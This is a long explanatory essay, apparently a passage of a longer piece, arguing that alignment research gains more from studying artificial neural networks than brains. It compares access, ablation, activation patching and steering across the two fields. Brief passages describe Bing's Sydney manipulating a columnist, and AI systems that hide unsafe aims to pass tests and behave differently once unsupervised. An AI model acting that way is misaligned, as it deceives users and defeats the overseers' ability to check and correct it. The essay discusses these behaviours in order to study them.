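# Why studying artificial neural networks directly may beat studying brains for alignment

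## The argument in five premises

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value, including in situations its training did not cover. Today's AI systems are artificial neural networks, large mathematical structures that acquire their abilities from training on examples, and alignment researchers want to know how they produce their outputs. Some look to neuroscience for help, since neuroscientists have spent decades on a similar problem. Others think researchers would make more progress for the same effort by studying the networks directly. Anyone who has a network's files can read it completely, alter it at will and copy it exactly, but researchers can do very little of this with a brain. The argument is about where to put the next year of work or the next million dollars if the aim is alignment.

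### Alignment, networks and interpretability

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, tested a version of the Bing search engine with a chat assistant. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault recounts the episode in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The assistant, which called itself Sydney, wrote about wanting to hack computers, declared its love for Roose and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Its makers meant to build a research assistant. Sydney could do little harm because it could only converse, but other AI systems now operate computers on their own, and a similar failure in one of those would be much more serious.

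Good behaviour in a pre-release test doesn't establish that a system has safe aims, because a system hiding unsafe aims would also pass. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra to compare the tester to an eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run a company, when some of the candidates are manipulators. A system that behaves well while people control it may behave differently once they don't. If researchers could read a system's aims from its internals, they would not have to infer them from its behaviour.

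What would they be reading? A network consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the values of the units that feed into this one. The *w*'s are the weights, which determine how strongly each of those units raises this one's value or, if the weight is negative, lowers it. Training sets the weights and the constant *b*. The result *a* is the unit's activation, which varies with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights.

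Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, a program scores the output, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the score. After a very large number of rounds, the network is good at the task, though nobody has written down how to do it. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, a pioneer of research into how networks work internally, points out that people cannot write a program that translates text really well but can train a network that does. He wants to know how the network does it.

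*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of interpretability research as explaining a model's outputs, in terms a person can follow, from the input and the model's internal structure. Such explanations might help predict what the model will do across a wide range of circumstances. Alignment needs these predictions for situations that training left out. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article in the online journal Distill, compares the task to working out what a computer program does from its compiled machine code alone. Dario Amodei gives an example of a finding in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). When someone asks a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, activity representing Dallas triggers activity representing Texas, which combines with activity representing "capital" to produce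 the answer Austin. Alignment researchers would like to trace how a model produces a lie in the same way.

Neuroscience could help align AI through what researchers discover about brains, or by supplying methods for studying artificial networks. Only the first competes with the study of networks, and the argument below is directed only at it. As an example of the second, He et al. recommend that interpretability researchers adopt a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It may do so by adding decimal digits and carrying, and its parts may be gears or silicon. Applied to deception, the scheme raises questions at each level: what counts as lying for an AI system, how the model combines its representation of the truth with an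 intention to deceive, and which units carry out that procedure. He et al. think interpretability has concentrated on the parts and neglected the question of what the system computes. They may be right, but a researcher who follows their advice is still studying networks.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Researchers can read a network completely, and a brain only in part.
2. Researchers can alter a network precisely and copy it exactly. Brains allow rougher interventions and no copies.
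3. Access of this kind produces understanding.
4. A correct finding therefore costs far less in a network than in a brain.
5. Findings about networks are worth enough to alignment for the saving to count.

Therefore, the next unit of research effort for alignment should go to networks.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about laboratory practice that hardly anyone disputes. A sceptic should start with premise 3, because having every number in a system does not guarantee that we can explain how it works. Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that recordings of brain activity became much larger and finer in scale over the past decade, but researchers still lacked a theory linking the brain's computations to intelligent behaviour. If much more data did not produce such a theory for brains, it is fair to ask why complete data would produce one for networks. A defender can answer that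 complete data combined with free intervention differs in kind from a better sample, but would need to show this.

The last two premises work as a pair. Write *c*_N and *c*_B for the cost of the next correct finding about networks and about brains, and *v*_N and *v*_B for what each finding is worth to alignment. The next unit of effort belongs with networks if

*v*_N / *c*_N > *v*_B / *c*_B, or equivalently *c*_B / *c*_N > *v*_B / *v*_N.

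Suppose, for illustration, that a finding about a network takes a hundredth of the resources that a finding about a brain takes. The conclusion then fails only if a finding about a brain is more than a hundred times as valuable to alignment. This wide margin explains why people who accept premise 4 tend to find the whole argument obvious. But the argument could still fail if alignment needs something that brains contain and no network does. In that case, *v*_B / *v*_N could be enormous, because findings about networks would miss what alignment needs.

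The costs in the formula are those of the *next* finding. A field with many researchers may have used up its easy discoveries, so a low average cost in the past does not mean the next finding will also cost little.

### Who has argued this

The claims about access go back to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a short essay that Olah posted in March 2021. Olah had worked on interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, and he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He admits that he knows little about neuroscience, and says he is struck by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's. He lists six advantages, including that researchers can record every unit, know the connection strengths and study the same network as many other people. He adds as a bonus that experiments raise fewer moral concerns.

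Olah's essay makes only part of this argument. He wrote it for people who already study networks, and he advises them to exploit their advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", given how slowly brilliant neuroscientists have progressed without them. He does not rank the two fields as investments, and he never mentions alignment. He asserts premises 1 and 2 outright. He comes close to premise 3 when he writes that researchers have, in principle, everything they need to reason their way to an understanding of the network, though he calls this tricky. He implies premise 4 and does not include premise 5.

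Beren Millidge, who had worked in neuroscience, came nearer to the full argument in a dispute about the value of interpretability. In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter S. Park had argued that advanced AI systems will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. If so, detailed knowledge of a network's internals would do little to help researchers predict its behavior. Park cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of a brain, which he thought failed because the brain is irreducible in this sense. He anticipated the objection that researchers can access networks more easily than brains and granted it some force, but guessed that easier access would speed up progress only moderately.

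Millidge made that reply but put the difference much higher, writing that results from networks come orders of magnitude faster and more easily. An interpretability researcher can load a model, make a precise change, look at as many outputs as she likes and start again. A neuroscientist may train mice for months, insert probes and get noisy data from a tiny fraction of the neurons that matter. He suspected that the brain-modelling failure came from ordinary mismanagement and hype, and thought it a poor guide to neuroscience in general. In his experience, the field had advanced a great deal in twenty years, though probably too slowly to help alignment if advanced AI arrives soon.

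Millidge affirms premises 1, 2 and 4 but is more cautious about 3 and 5. He agrees with Park that nobody will predict everything an advanced system does. He hopes instead for answers to coarser questions, such as whether a model is deceptive. In the longer run, he hopes for a general theory of how networks form their representations, which he expects would be very important for alignment but would not solve it. He thinks interpretability looks like a good bet. In reply, Park repeats his doubt that interpretability will move quickly enough, but he does not defend neuroscience as the faster route.

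In his keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference, Olah asked neuroscientists to help explain large language models. He argued that the models are easier to study than brains, and that anyone who cannot explain the models probably cannot explain the brain either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) says he was right on the technical points but misjudged his audience, which applauded an antagonistic question. By its account, researchers who mainly care about intelligent systems have mostly moved to AI already, where there is much more money, and those who remain want to understand animals and brains. The argument does not persuade them because its conclusion holds only for people whose goal is alignment.

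### The case for brains, and who stands to gain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a research roadmap of more than a hundred pages, is the fullest statement of the opposing position. It notes that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. Humans also cope with conditions very different from any they have met before, explore without seriously harming themselves, understand what a speaker means, and cooperate. The roadmap argues that these abilities depend on how the brain is built and how it learns, so researchers who worked out the relevant mechanisms might transfer them to AI. Its proposals include building digital twins (networks trained to reproduce the recorded activity of a particular brain or brain region), using brain data to fine-tune AI systems, and trying to infer what the brain's own learning optimises. Because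 humans are also prone to war, bias and favouritism, it proposes copying only selected properties. It acknowledges that some of the most promising routes are infeasible today for lack of data and tools, and argues for investment on those grounds.

Mineault and colleagues accept most of what Olah claims about access. They call interpretability "in a sense, an ideal neuroscience", because its practitioners can measure and edit everything without slow biological experiments. They disagree mainly about how valuable a finding about the brain is, *v*_B in the formula above. They think brains hold answers to safety problems that AI research has failed to solve on its own, so studying brains may still be the better choice even though it takes more resources.

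Both camps recommend putting money and people into the kind of work they do themselves. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company will try to use interpretability commercially for "a unique advantage". He also advises neuroscientists to consider the field, then mentions open positions on Anthropic's team. The roadmap's first three authors list the Amaranth Foundation as an affiliation, and several others work at institutions that record or map brains, such as the Allen Institute and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The roadmap names funders of AI safety as one of its two audiences and calls for large-scale spending on neural recording. Its acknowledgements thank James Fickel for his "unwavering support".

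### Two claims the argument does not need

Someone could accept all five premises and still think neuroscience useful for alignment. The inequality above compares returns on the next unit of effort, and those returns can be higher for networks even when *v*_B is well above zero. The inequality could also reverse if a new recording technique made findings about brains much easier to obtain, or if the easy discoveries about networks ran out. To refute the argument, an objector would have to show that lessons from the brain are frequent or valuable enough to justify the effort of finding them, so one valuable lesson is not sufficient.

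The argument also doesn't require interpretability to succeed. Amodei believes it will, and would bet strongly on a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He gives Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Karnofsky is much less sure. If transformative AI is less than a decade away, he puts the chance of even basic "mind-reading", such as telling whether a system is deceiving people, at around 50/50. He also takes seriously the possibility that networks stay about as hard to learn from as human brains. That would damage premise 4, since the cost advantage would mostly disappear. Otherwise, a project with poor odds can still be a better use of the next million dollars than one with worse odds.

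The five premises only compare studying networks with studying brains. Networks may be the better object of study even if access provides only Park's "moderate" speed-up. But Park would fund neither. He prefers simple safety plans that do not depend on a system's inner details, such as restricting what the system can do, and the premises give no reason to think that studying networks is better than a plan like his.

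## What can be read in a network and in a brain

Premise 1 is that researchers can read a network completely but a brain only in part. A complete reading of a network covers the weights, the activations on any input, the program that runs it, the algorithm and data that trained it, and any copies its developers saved during training. Neuroscientists have some counterpart to each of these. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, judged that researchers have far more access to networks than experimenters can get in even the simplest animals. Her example was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Biologists have mapped its nervous system more often than any other, so it is the most favourable case for brains in this comparison.

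### Weights and wiring

A network's weights are numbers in a file. In a language model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, each layer passes on 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). By a standard rule of thumb, such a model has 12 × 32 × 4,096² weights, or about 6.4 billion. At two bytes each, they occupy 13 gigabytes, which is small enough to fit on a phone. The program that runs the model specifies its computational graph, meaning which operation feeds which, and nothing outside that graph affects the result.

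A network can contain less to read than its size suggests. Olah points out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that many image networks apply the same weights at every position in a picture. He counts about 1,000 distinct units in the early visual layers of one such network, InceptionV1, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.

The nearest thing in neuroscience is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in computers, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) note that the microscope shows where neurons meet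 but very little of the chemistry there, which helps determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. A connectome therefore resembles the computational graph more than the weights. The worm's connectome turned out to be incomplete even as a graph.

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and his colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after about fifteen years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. They pieced the map together from five animals and listed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links. In 2011 *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described a major gap in White's map, among the neurons of the ventral cord. It said that wiring diagrams are probably necessary for understanding a nervous system, but perhaps not sufficient.

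Randi, Sharma and colleagues (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023) tested how much a worm's wiring predicts about how signals travel between its neurons. They engineered worms in which every neuron carried two proteins, one that activates the neuron under a flash of light and one that glows when the neuron is active. They held 113 worms still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and filmed the others. The recordings covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

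They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome. The simulation took the strength of each connection from the published maps, and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from the genes that the neurons express. They scored the predicted responses with the usual measure of fit:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after rescaling to fit the data as well as possible. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. But some pairs responded strongly when the wiring predicted almost no response, and many directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

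To check whether the simulation simply had the wrong strengths and signs, Randi and colleagues chose the ones that best matched their measurements, using only connections in the map. The fit improved but was still poor. Part of the reason is that worm neurons also release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on neurons that the releasing cell doesn't touch, sometimes within a second. In 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still badly. A map of contacts can't show these signals, so modellers who start from the map may miss them. The simulation in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, for instance, doesn't include them.

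The negative score comes from one simulation, which relied on common assumptions about timing, and from worms that could not move and were less active than normal. A better model might score higher with the same map.

Wiring has predicted a good deal in the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of more than 127,400 neurons in the adult fly's brain, built by a team that included one of their co-authors, Philip Shiu. The team estimated each connection's strength from its number of synapses and its sign from the neurotransmitter they expected the neuron to release. They fitted only one number, an overall scale. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. The tests concerned feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already knew well, and the team had set the scale using the feeding circuit. So researchers can use a connectome to answer some questions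 about which neurons drive a behaviour. But they have to estimate the connection strengths from a proxy and check the estimates on live flies, whereas an artificial network's strengths are stored in its file.

### Activations and recordings

A program can save the activation of every unit while a network runs, including the weighted sum before the fixed function *f* transforms it. The program reads these values directly, so there is no measurement noise. A second run on the same input gives the same values, apart from rounding differences between computers. Neurons in the cortex are noisy, and Mineault and colleagues point out that neuroscientists generally need a powerful statistical model to estimate a neuron's underlying firing rate on a single trial.

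For the 32-layer model above, suppose a researcher wants to keep the list of numbers that each layer passes on, over a text of a million tokens. At two bytes per number this takes

32 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 262 GB,

which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The values computed inside each layer would add several times as much. Processing the text takes about two operations per weight per token, or 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and one current data-centre chip can do that in a few minutes.

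The file grows with the text, however. For ten trillion tokens, a plausible size for a large model's training set, the same record would take up 2.6 exabytes (2.6 billion gigabytes), more than the one exabyte that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a synapse-level scan of a whole mouse brain. Storing every activation would be impractical, so in practice complete access means that a researcher can recompute any activation she wants.

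Nobody can rerun a brain, so neuroscientists have to record its activity as it happens. Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Electrodes can time each spike, but one experiment usually records hundreds of neurons, or at most a few thousand. To record more, researchers use calcium imaging, filming a protein that glows as calcium enters an active neuron. The glow changes slowly, so spikes that are close together in time blur into one another. The table shows how far wiring maps and recordings had progressed by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

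| Animal | Neurons | Wiring at the level of synapses | Large recordings of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete or nearly complete maps of several animals | About 150 in a moving worm, 1.7 times a second, for 16 minutes |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 in the brain | Images of whole brains; tracing still under correction | Over 70,000, about once a second, for two hours |
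| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain with nerve cord | Whole brain 28 times a second, too coarse to separate every neuron |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million in the cortex, twice a second |
| Human | About 86 billion in the brain | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | About 100 at once from one probe during surgery |

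No one had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling them apart, even in the worm. Its body bends and stretches as it crawls, so researchers easily lose track of which neuron is which under the microscope.

Mineault and colleagues cite the recording of a million mouse neurons as the current high point for mammals. It covers about 1.4% of the animal's brain. The microscope sampled each neuron every half second, but some mouse neurons fire 50 times a second or more. At two million values a second, it would take just over 18 hours to record as many numbers as the 262 GB file holds. The MICrONS consortium took six days, in fourteen 80-minute sessions, to record nearly 20 hours of activity from about 75,000 neurons. The mice in both experiments had their heads fixed in place, which prevented most of their normal behavior. The signal from each neuron also tends to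 get noisier as a microscope covers more neurons.

MICrONS also mapped the wiring of the cubic millimetre of tissue it had filmed. The combined data are the closest equivalent in a mammal to having the weights and activations of the same artificial network. The tissue contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses among them. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected the reconstructions of just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Zanichelli and colleagues call data sets that combine structure and activity from one individual exceptionally rare.

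All of these figures should improve. By their estimate, the rate at which researchers can collect data from neurons has increased about a hundredfold since 2008. In mammals, though, they expect the mapping of wiring to advance further than the recording of activity. Light scatters in brain tissue, so a microscope can pick out single neurons only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain, and they foresee no technology that would record all 70 million neurons at useful speeds. Mapping the wiring has no comparable barrier because it uses dead tissue, which can be imaged slowly. If they are right, mouse researchers may one day have a nearly complete wiring diagram but recordings from only a small part of it, and would have to infer the rest of the activity.

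The human brain matters most to the case for neuroscience in alignment, but it is the hardest brain to read. Researchers cannot use calcium imaging on living people. Electrode grids in the cortex have worked for years in some patients, but typically pick up well under 150 separate neurons. A newer probe can record about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery, while the brain moves with every heartbeat and breath. In the mapped cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 cells. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain but averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. So a researcher who wants to study human values in the brain must settle for averages over large groups of neurons, record a very small share of individual neurons, or work on an animal.

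Brains have some features that make them easier to interpret. Mineault and colleagues mention that neurons with similar responses often sit close together, and that the brain's division into specialised areas may also help. Networks seem to pack concepts more densely, representing more concepts than they have units (superposition). These differences affect how hard a recording is to interpret, but they don't make a recording of a brain more complete. Completeness also matters, because a neuroscientist with a partial recording can blame whatever her explanation misses on an unrecorded region or an unmeasured chemical. Lindsay observes that researchers who study a network can't explain away gaps in this way.

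### How each system learned

Some alignment questions require looking at how a model learned as well as at the finished system. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests because it learned a general lesson or because its training contained those very requests.

Developers know a network's learning rule exactly, since they wrote it. In its simplest form, each step changes every weight *w* by

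Δ*w* = −*η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* measures how badly the network did on the current examples, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which *L* changes as that weight changes, and *η* sets the size of the step. A researcher who has the weights and the examples can compute how a given batch of text changed any weight in the model.

Nobody can write down such a rule for a whole brain. Neuroscientists know of several ways in which connections change. For example, a connection grows stronger when the first neuron tends to fire just before the second. But they lack the measurements to say how these changes add up across a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data set on such changes in larval zebrafish, which are transparent and among the easiest vertebrates to film. They write that even in the worm, the molecular processes that strengthen some connections but not others are only partly understood.

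An animal's counterpart to a training set would be everything it has sensed and done in its life, along with whatever evolution built into it before birth. In every species that Zanichelli and colleagues examined, the lifespan is at least 100 to 1,000 times longer than the longest recording of brain activity. In laboratory flies, which can live for more than two months, one group filmed a small set of neurons for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week, for a total of more than 15 hours.

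Developers also save copies of a network, usually called checkpoints, during training. If the finished model shows a worrying behavior, they can test the checkpoints in sequence to find when it appeared, then look at what changed in the weights around that time. A brain can yield at most one connectome, because the animal has to die first. Biologists have mapped worms at five stages of development, but each map comes from a different worm. Even among adults of the same age, up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms. A difference between a young worm's map and an older worm's may therefore reflect development or just variation between individuals.

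### Who holds the files

The comparison so far has assumed that the researcher has the network's files, but few people have them for the most capable models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so an outsider can usually only send text and read the response. An outsider can therefore read less of a leading closed model than a biologist can of a worm, because the biologist can see the worm's wiring and watch half its neurons.

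Outside researchers therefore work mostly on open-weight models, which anyone can download but which tend to trail the best closed models by some months. Many developers who publish weights keep the training data secret, and often the checkpoints too. A few research groups release the weights, data and checkpoints together, generally for models well below the leading ones. Premise 1 is fully true for a company's own staff and for these fully open models. For an ordinary open-weight model, it holds for the weights and activations but not for the training history.

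A researcher who has a network's weights but not its training data can still compute every activation and trace every step from input to output. She lacks evidence about how training shaped the network, however, and can't directly check whether a test with reassuring results had already appeared in the training data. This gap matters for alignment, but neuroscientists face the same gap with every animal they study.

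The closed weights are a more serious problem, because outsiders can't inspect the models that alignment researchers worry about most. A funder may not be able to buy independent work on those models' internals at any price. But a company could remove this obstacle by deciding to give an outside team access, while no such decision could give a neuroscientist the activity of every neuron in a mouse.

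## Interventions and identical copies

Premise 2 is that researchers can alter and copy a network in ways that aren't possible with a brain. Altering it matters because even a complete reading of a network doesn't show which parts cause a behaviour. A unit may be active every time a model lies and still contribute nothing to the lie. To find out whether it contributes, a researcher has to change the unit and see whether the lie changes.

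### Ablation and lesions

Ablation means switching off part of a network or brain to see what changes. In a network, the researcher adds a few lines of code that overwrite the chosen activations during a run, then compares the output with that of a normal run. Zero is the obvious replacement value, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that it has no special meaning for a unit. If a unit normally takes values between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 gives later layers a value they never receive in ordinary use, so researchers often substitute the unit's average over many texts. Either way, the code overwrites only the chosen units, and the change ends with the run. Olah mentions two early results in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*. When researchers ablated certain units in an image generator, trees or windows disappeared from its pictures.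 Another group ablated features in a game-playing agent, which became blind to one kind of enemy but kept its other skills.

Neuroscientists have studied the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound, since 1875. At first they mostly cut out pieces of it to see what the animal could no longer do. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) compares these lesions with the reversible methods that came later.

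| Method | How it silences neurons | How long it lasts | What makes it imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Surgery removes the tissue | Permanently | It can cut fibres that only pass through, and connected areas may degenerate |
| Local drug | The drug increases inhibition | Minutes to several days | The drug spreads |
| Cooling | Chilled neurons fire less | Starts within minutes; recovery takes up to an hour | Cooled blood vessels chill other areas |
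| Chemogenetics | A drug acts on receptors that researchers have added to chosen neurons genetically | Minutes to hours | The drug spreads, and some target neurons lack the receptor |
| Optogenetics | Light acts on light-sensitive proteins, added in the same way | Milliseconds to hours | Light reaches deep tissue poorly, and some target neurons lack the protein |

If an experimenter silences too little brain tissue, the animal may still be able to do the task with what remains, and if the experimenter silences too much, they will attribute the functions of neighbouring areas to the target. For example, animals that lose their primary auditory cortex become bad at locating sounds, and researchers used to attribute this to the loss of that area alone. But experiments aimed at it had often also silenced part of a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone. When one group inactivated the two areas separately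 and then together, only inactivating both produced the full deficit.

How long a brain region is silenced can also change the result. Rodents could still detect sounds after permanent removal of the primary auditory cortex, but temporary silencing impaired their detection, in some experiments severely. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird case that suggests one reason. Silencing one forebrain region disrupted the bird's behaviour because it disturbed a second region downstream. Once the second region had adjusted its activity, the behaviour recovered. So neither temporary nor permanent silencing reliably shows what the silenced region normally does. An artificial network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so the network does not heal or relearn during the measurement.

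The most precise method for intervening on brains is holographic optogenetics, which shapes laser light to hit several chosen neurons at once, usually to make them fire. In the mouse experiments of *Rapid rebalancing of co-tuned ensemble activity in the auditory cortex*, researchers aimed at a single neuron, then shifted the aim by 10, 20 and 30 micrometres. The response fell off quickly, which suggests a precision of about 15 micrometres, roughly the width of a cell. But precision depends on laser power. Data in *Bayesian target optimisation for high-precision holographic optogenetics* show that at high power a neuron may fire when the light lands 15 to 20 micrometres away, so aiming at one neuron can also make its neighbours fire. *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* reduces this problem by measuring how sensitive each neuron is to light at nearby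 points, then shifting the light to avoid activating the neighbours. These tools are improving quickly, but they require genetically modified neurons, which rules them out for nearly all research on people.

### Activation patching

Ablating a unit removes everything it carries. Activation patching is more selective, because the researcher replaces activations with those from another run of the same network. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

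1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one position in the text with those saved from the clean run. This is the patched run.

A language model gives every possible next token a number, and a higher number makes that token more likely. A convenient score is therefore the number for "Paris" minus the number for "Rome". Suppose the clean run scores 3.0, the corrupted run −1.0 and the patched run 2.0. Then

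effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Here the patched activations moved the model's output three quarters of the way from Rome to Paris. The researcher then repeats the third run for each layer and position to map where the relevant information is.

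The choice of prompts determines what patching reveals. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model represents the text's language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre would locate where it processes the landmark. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would show what determines which fact the model retrieves. A neuroscientist can show an animal two pictures that differ in one detail, but she can't replace the brain activity produced by one with the activity produced by the other. With holographic stimulation, she might replay a little of it in neurons she has both recorded and modified.

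The 0.75 shows that, for this pair of prompts, inserting those activations was enough to change most of the answer. This is causal evidence, which a recording alone can't provide. The activations may still not be necessary, because another part of the model might have done the same work. Nor does the rest of the network necessarily contribute the other 25%, since the effects of separate patches need not add up to 1. The result also doesn't show where the model computed the answer. Activations in a late layer already contain the results of earlier layers, so patching them can restore the behaviour even if the important step happened much earlier.

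To test whether the model needs certain activations to produce the behaviour, the researcher patches in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and checks whether the behaviour breaks. The two directions can give different results. Suppose part C of a network responds only when both A and B carry the right signal. Restoring A in the corrupted run does nothing because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, while corrupting A in the clean run has no effect because B still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss parts of one of these circuits.

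### Backup pathways

Language models often contain parts that can stand in for one another. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, another increased its effect to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%. At that rate, knocking out a part that normally adds 2.0 to the Paris score would lower the score by only 0.6, and the researcher would badly underestimate the part's importance. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation after knocking out single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer.

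Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no backup switches on at all. In their account, some units push against a signal all the time. When the signal weakens, their push weakens with it, so the output drops by less than it should. They write the contribution of a unit *r* to the answer as

*E*ᵣ(*λ*) = ownᵣ + *γ*ᵣ*λ*

Here *λ* is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. The unit contributes ownᵣ regardless of the signal, and *γ*ᵣ is how strongly it responds to the signal, with a negative value if it opposes the signal. A unit with ownᵣ = 0.5 and *γ*ᵣ = −1.5 contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 in the normal model and 0.5 when the signal is removed. A researcher who compares only those two states will see a gain of 1.5 and conclude that a backup has compensated for the missing signal.

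Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, and they turned down the signal in those neurons in steps. Of the 81 later units they examined, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them by opposing the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an older model, on the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Seven of the ten attention heads they could test there fitted the formula, and all seven opposed the signal. For the true-or-false task, though, they had picked units whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood, so other cases of compensation may work differently.

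Brains also have backups. Monkeys can move their eyes using either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, and *Methods matter* notes that electrically stimulating either area produces a quick eye movement. An animal that permanently loses one area has trouble for a while and then recovers, but losing both causes a lasting deficit.

Both fields therefore have to look for hidden backups, but the search is much easier in a network. If each layer of the 32-layer model from the last section has 32 attention heads, the model has 1,024 heads and 523,776 pairs of heads. A researcher could ablate every pair on a ten-token prompt by processing about five million tokens, which might take one data-centre chip half an hour. Testing each pair of areas in a monkey would require a new animal or a new surgery. Testing every combination eventually becomes impractical in networks too, since the same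 heads form 178 million groups of three.

### Steering, weight editing and input optimisation

Steering adds a direction to a network's activations while it runs. To find a direction for honesty, for instance, a researcher records one layer's activations on honest and dishonest responses and subtracts:

*v* = average activations (honest) − average activations (dishonest)

The researcher then replaces the layer's activations *h* with *h* + *αv* on new inputs, where *α* sets the strength. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this for every token at the fortieth layer of a language model. In a layer with 4,096 values, the vector *v* has 4,096 numbers, so the researcher can change each value by a different amount. She can also stop at any time.

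The brain technique closest to steering is electrical stimulation. The experimenter chooses the place and the current, but the current excites whatever cells and fibres lie near the electrode, including some that work against each other. Drugs that reach the whole brain also resemble steering because they shift activity in many places at once. But they take time to wear off, and nobody can set their effect neuron by neuron.

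Weight editing changes the network itself, and the researcher undoes it by reloading the original file. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* cites a group that rebuilt a large piece of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the model. Researchers can also blend two versions of a network. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, start with a base model and a version that has learned some unwanted behaviour, and compute every weight as

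*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(base) + *q* *W*(trained)

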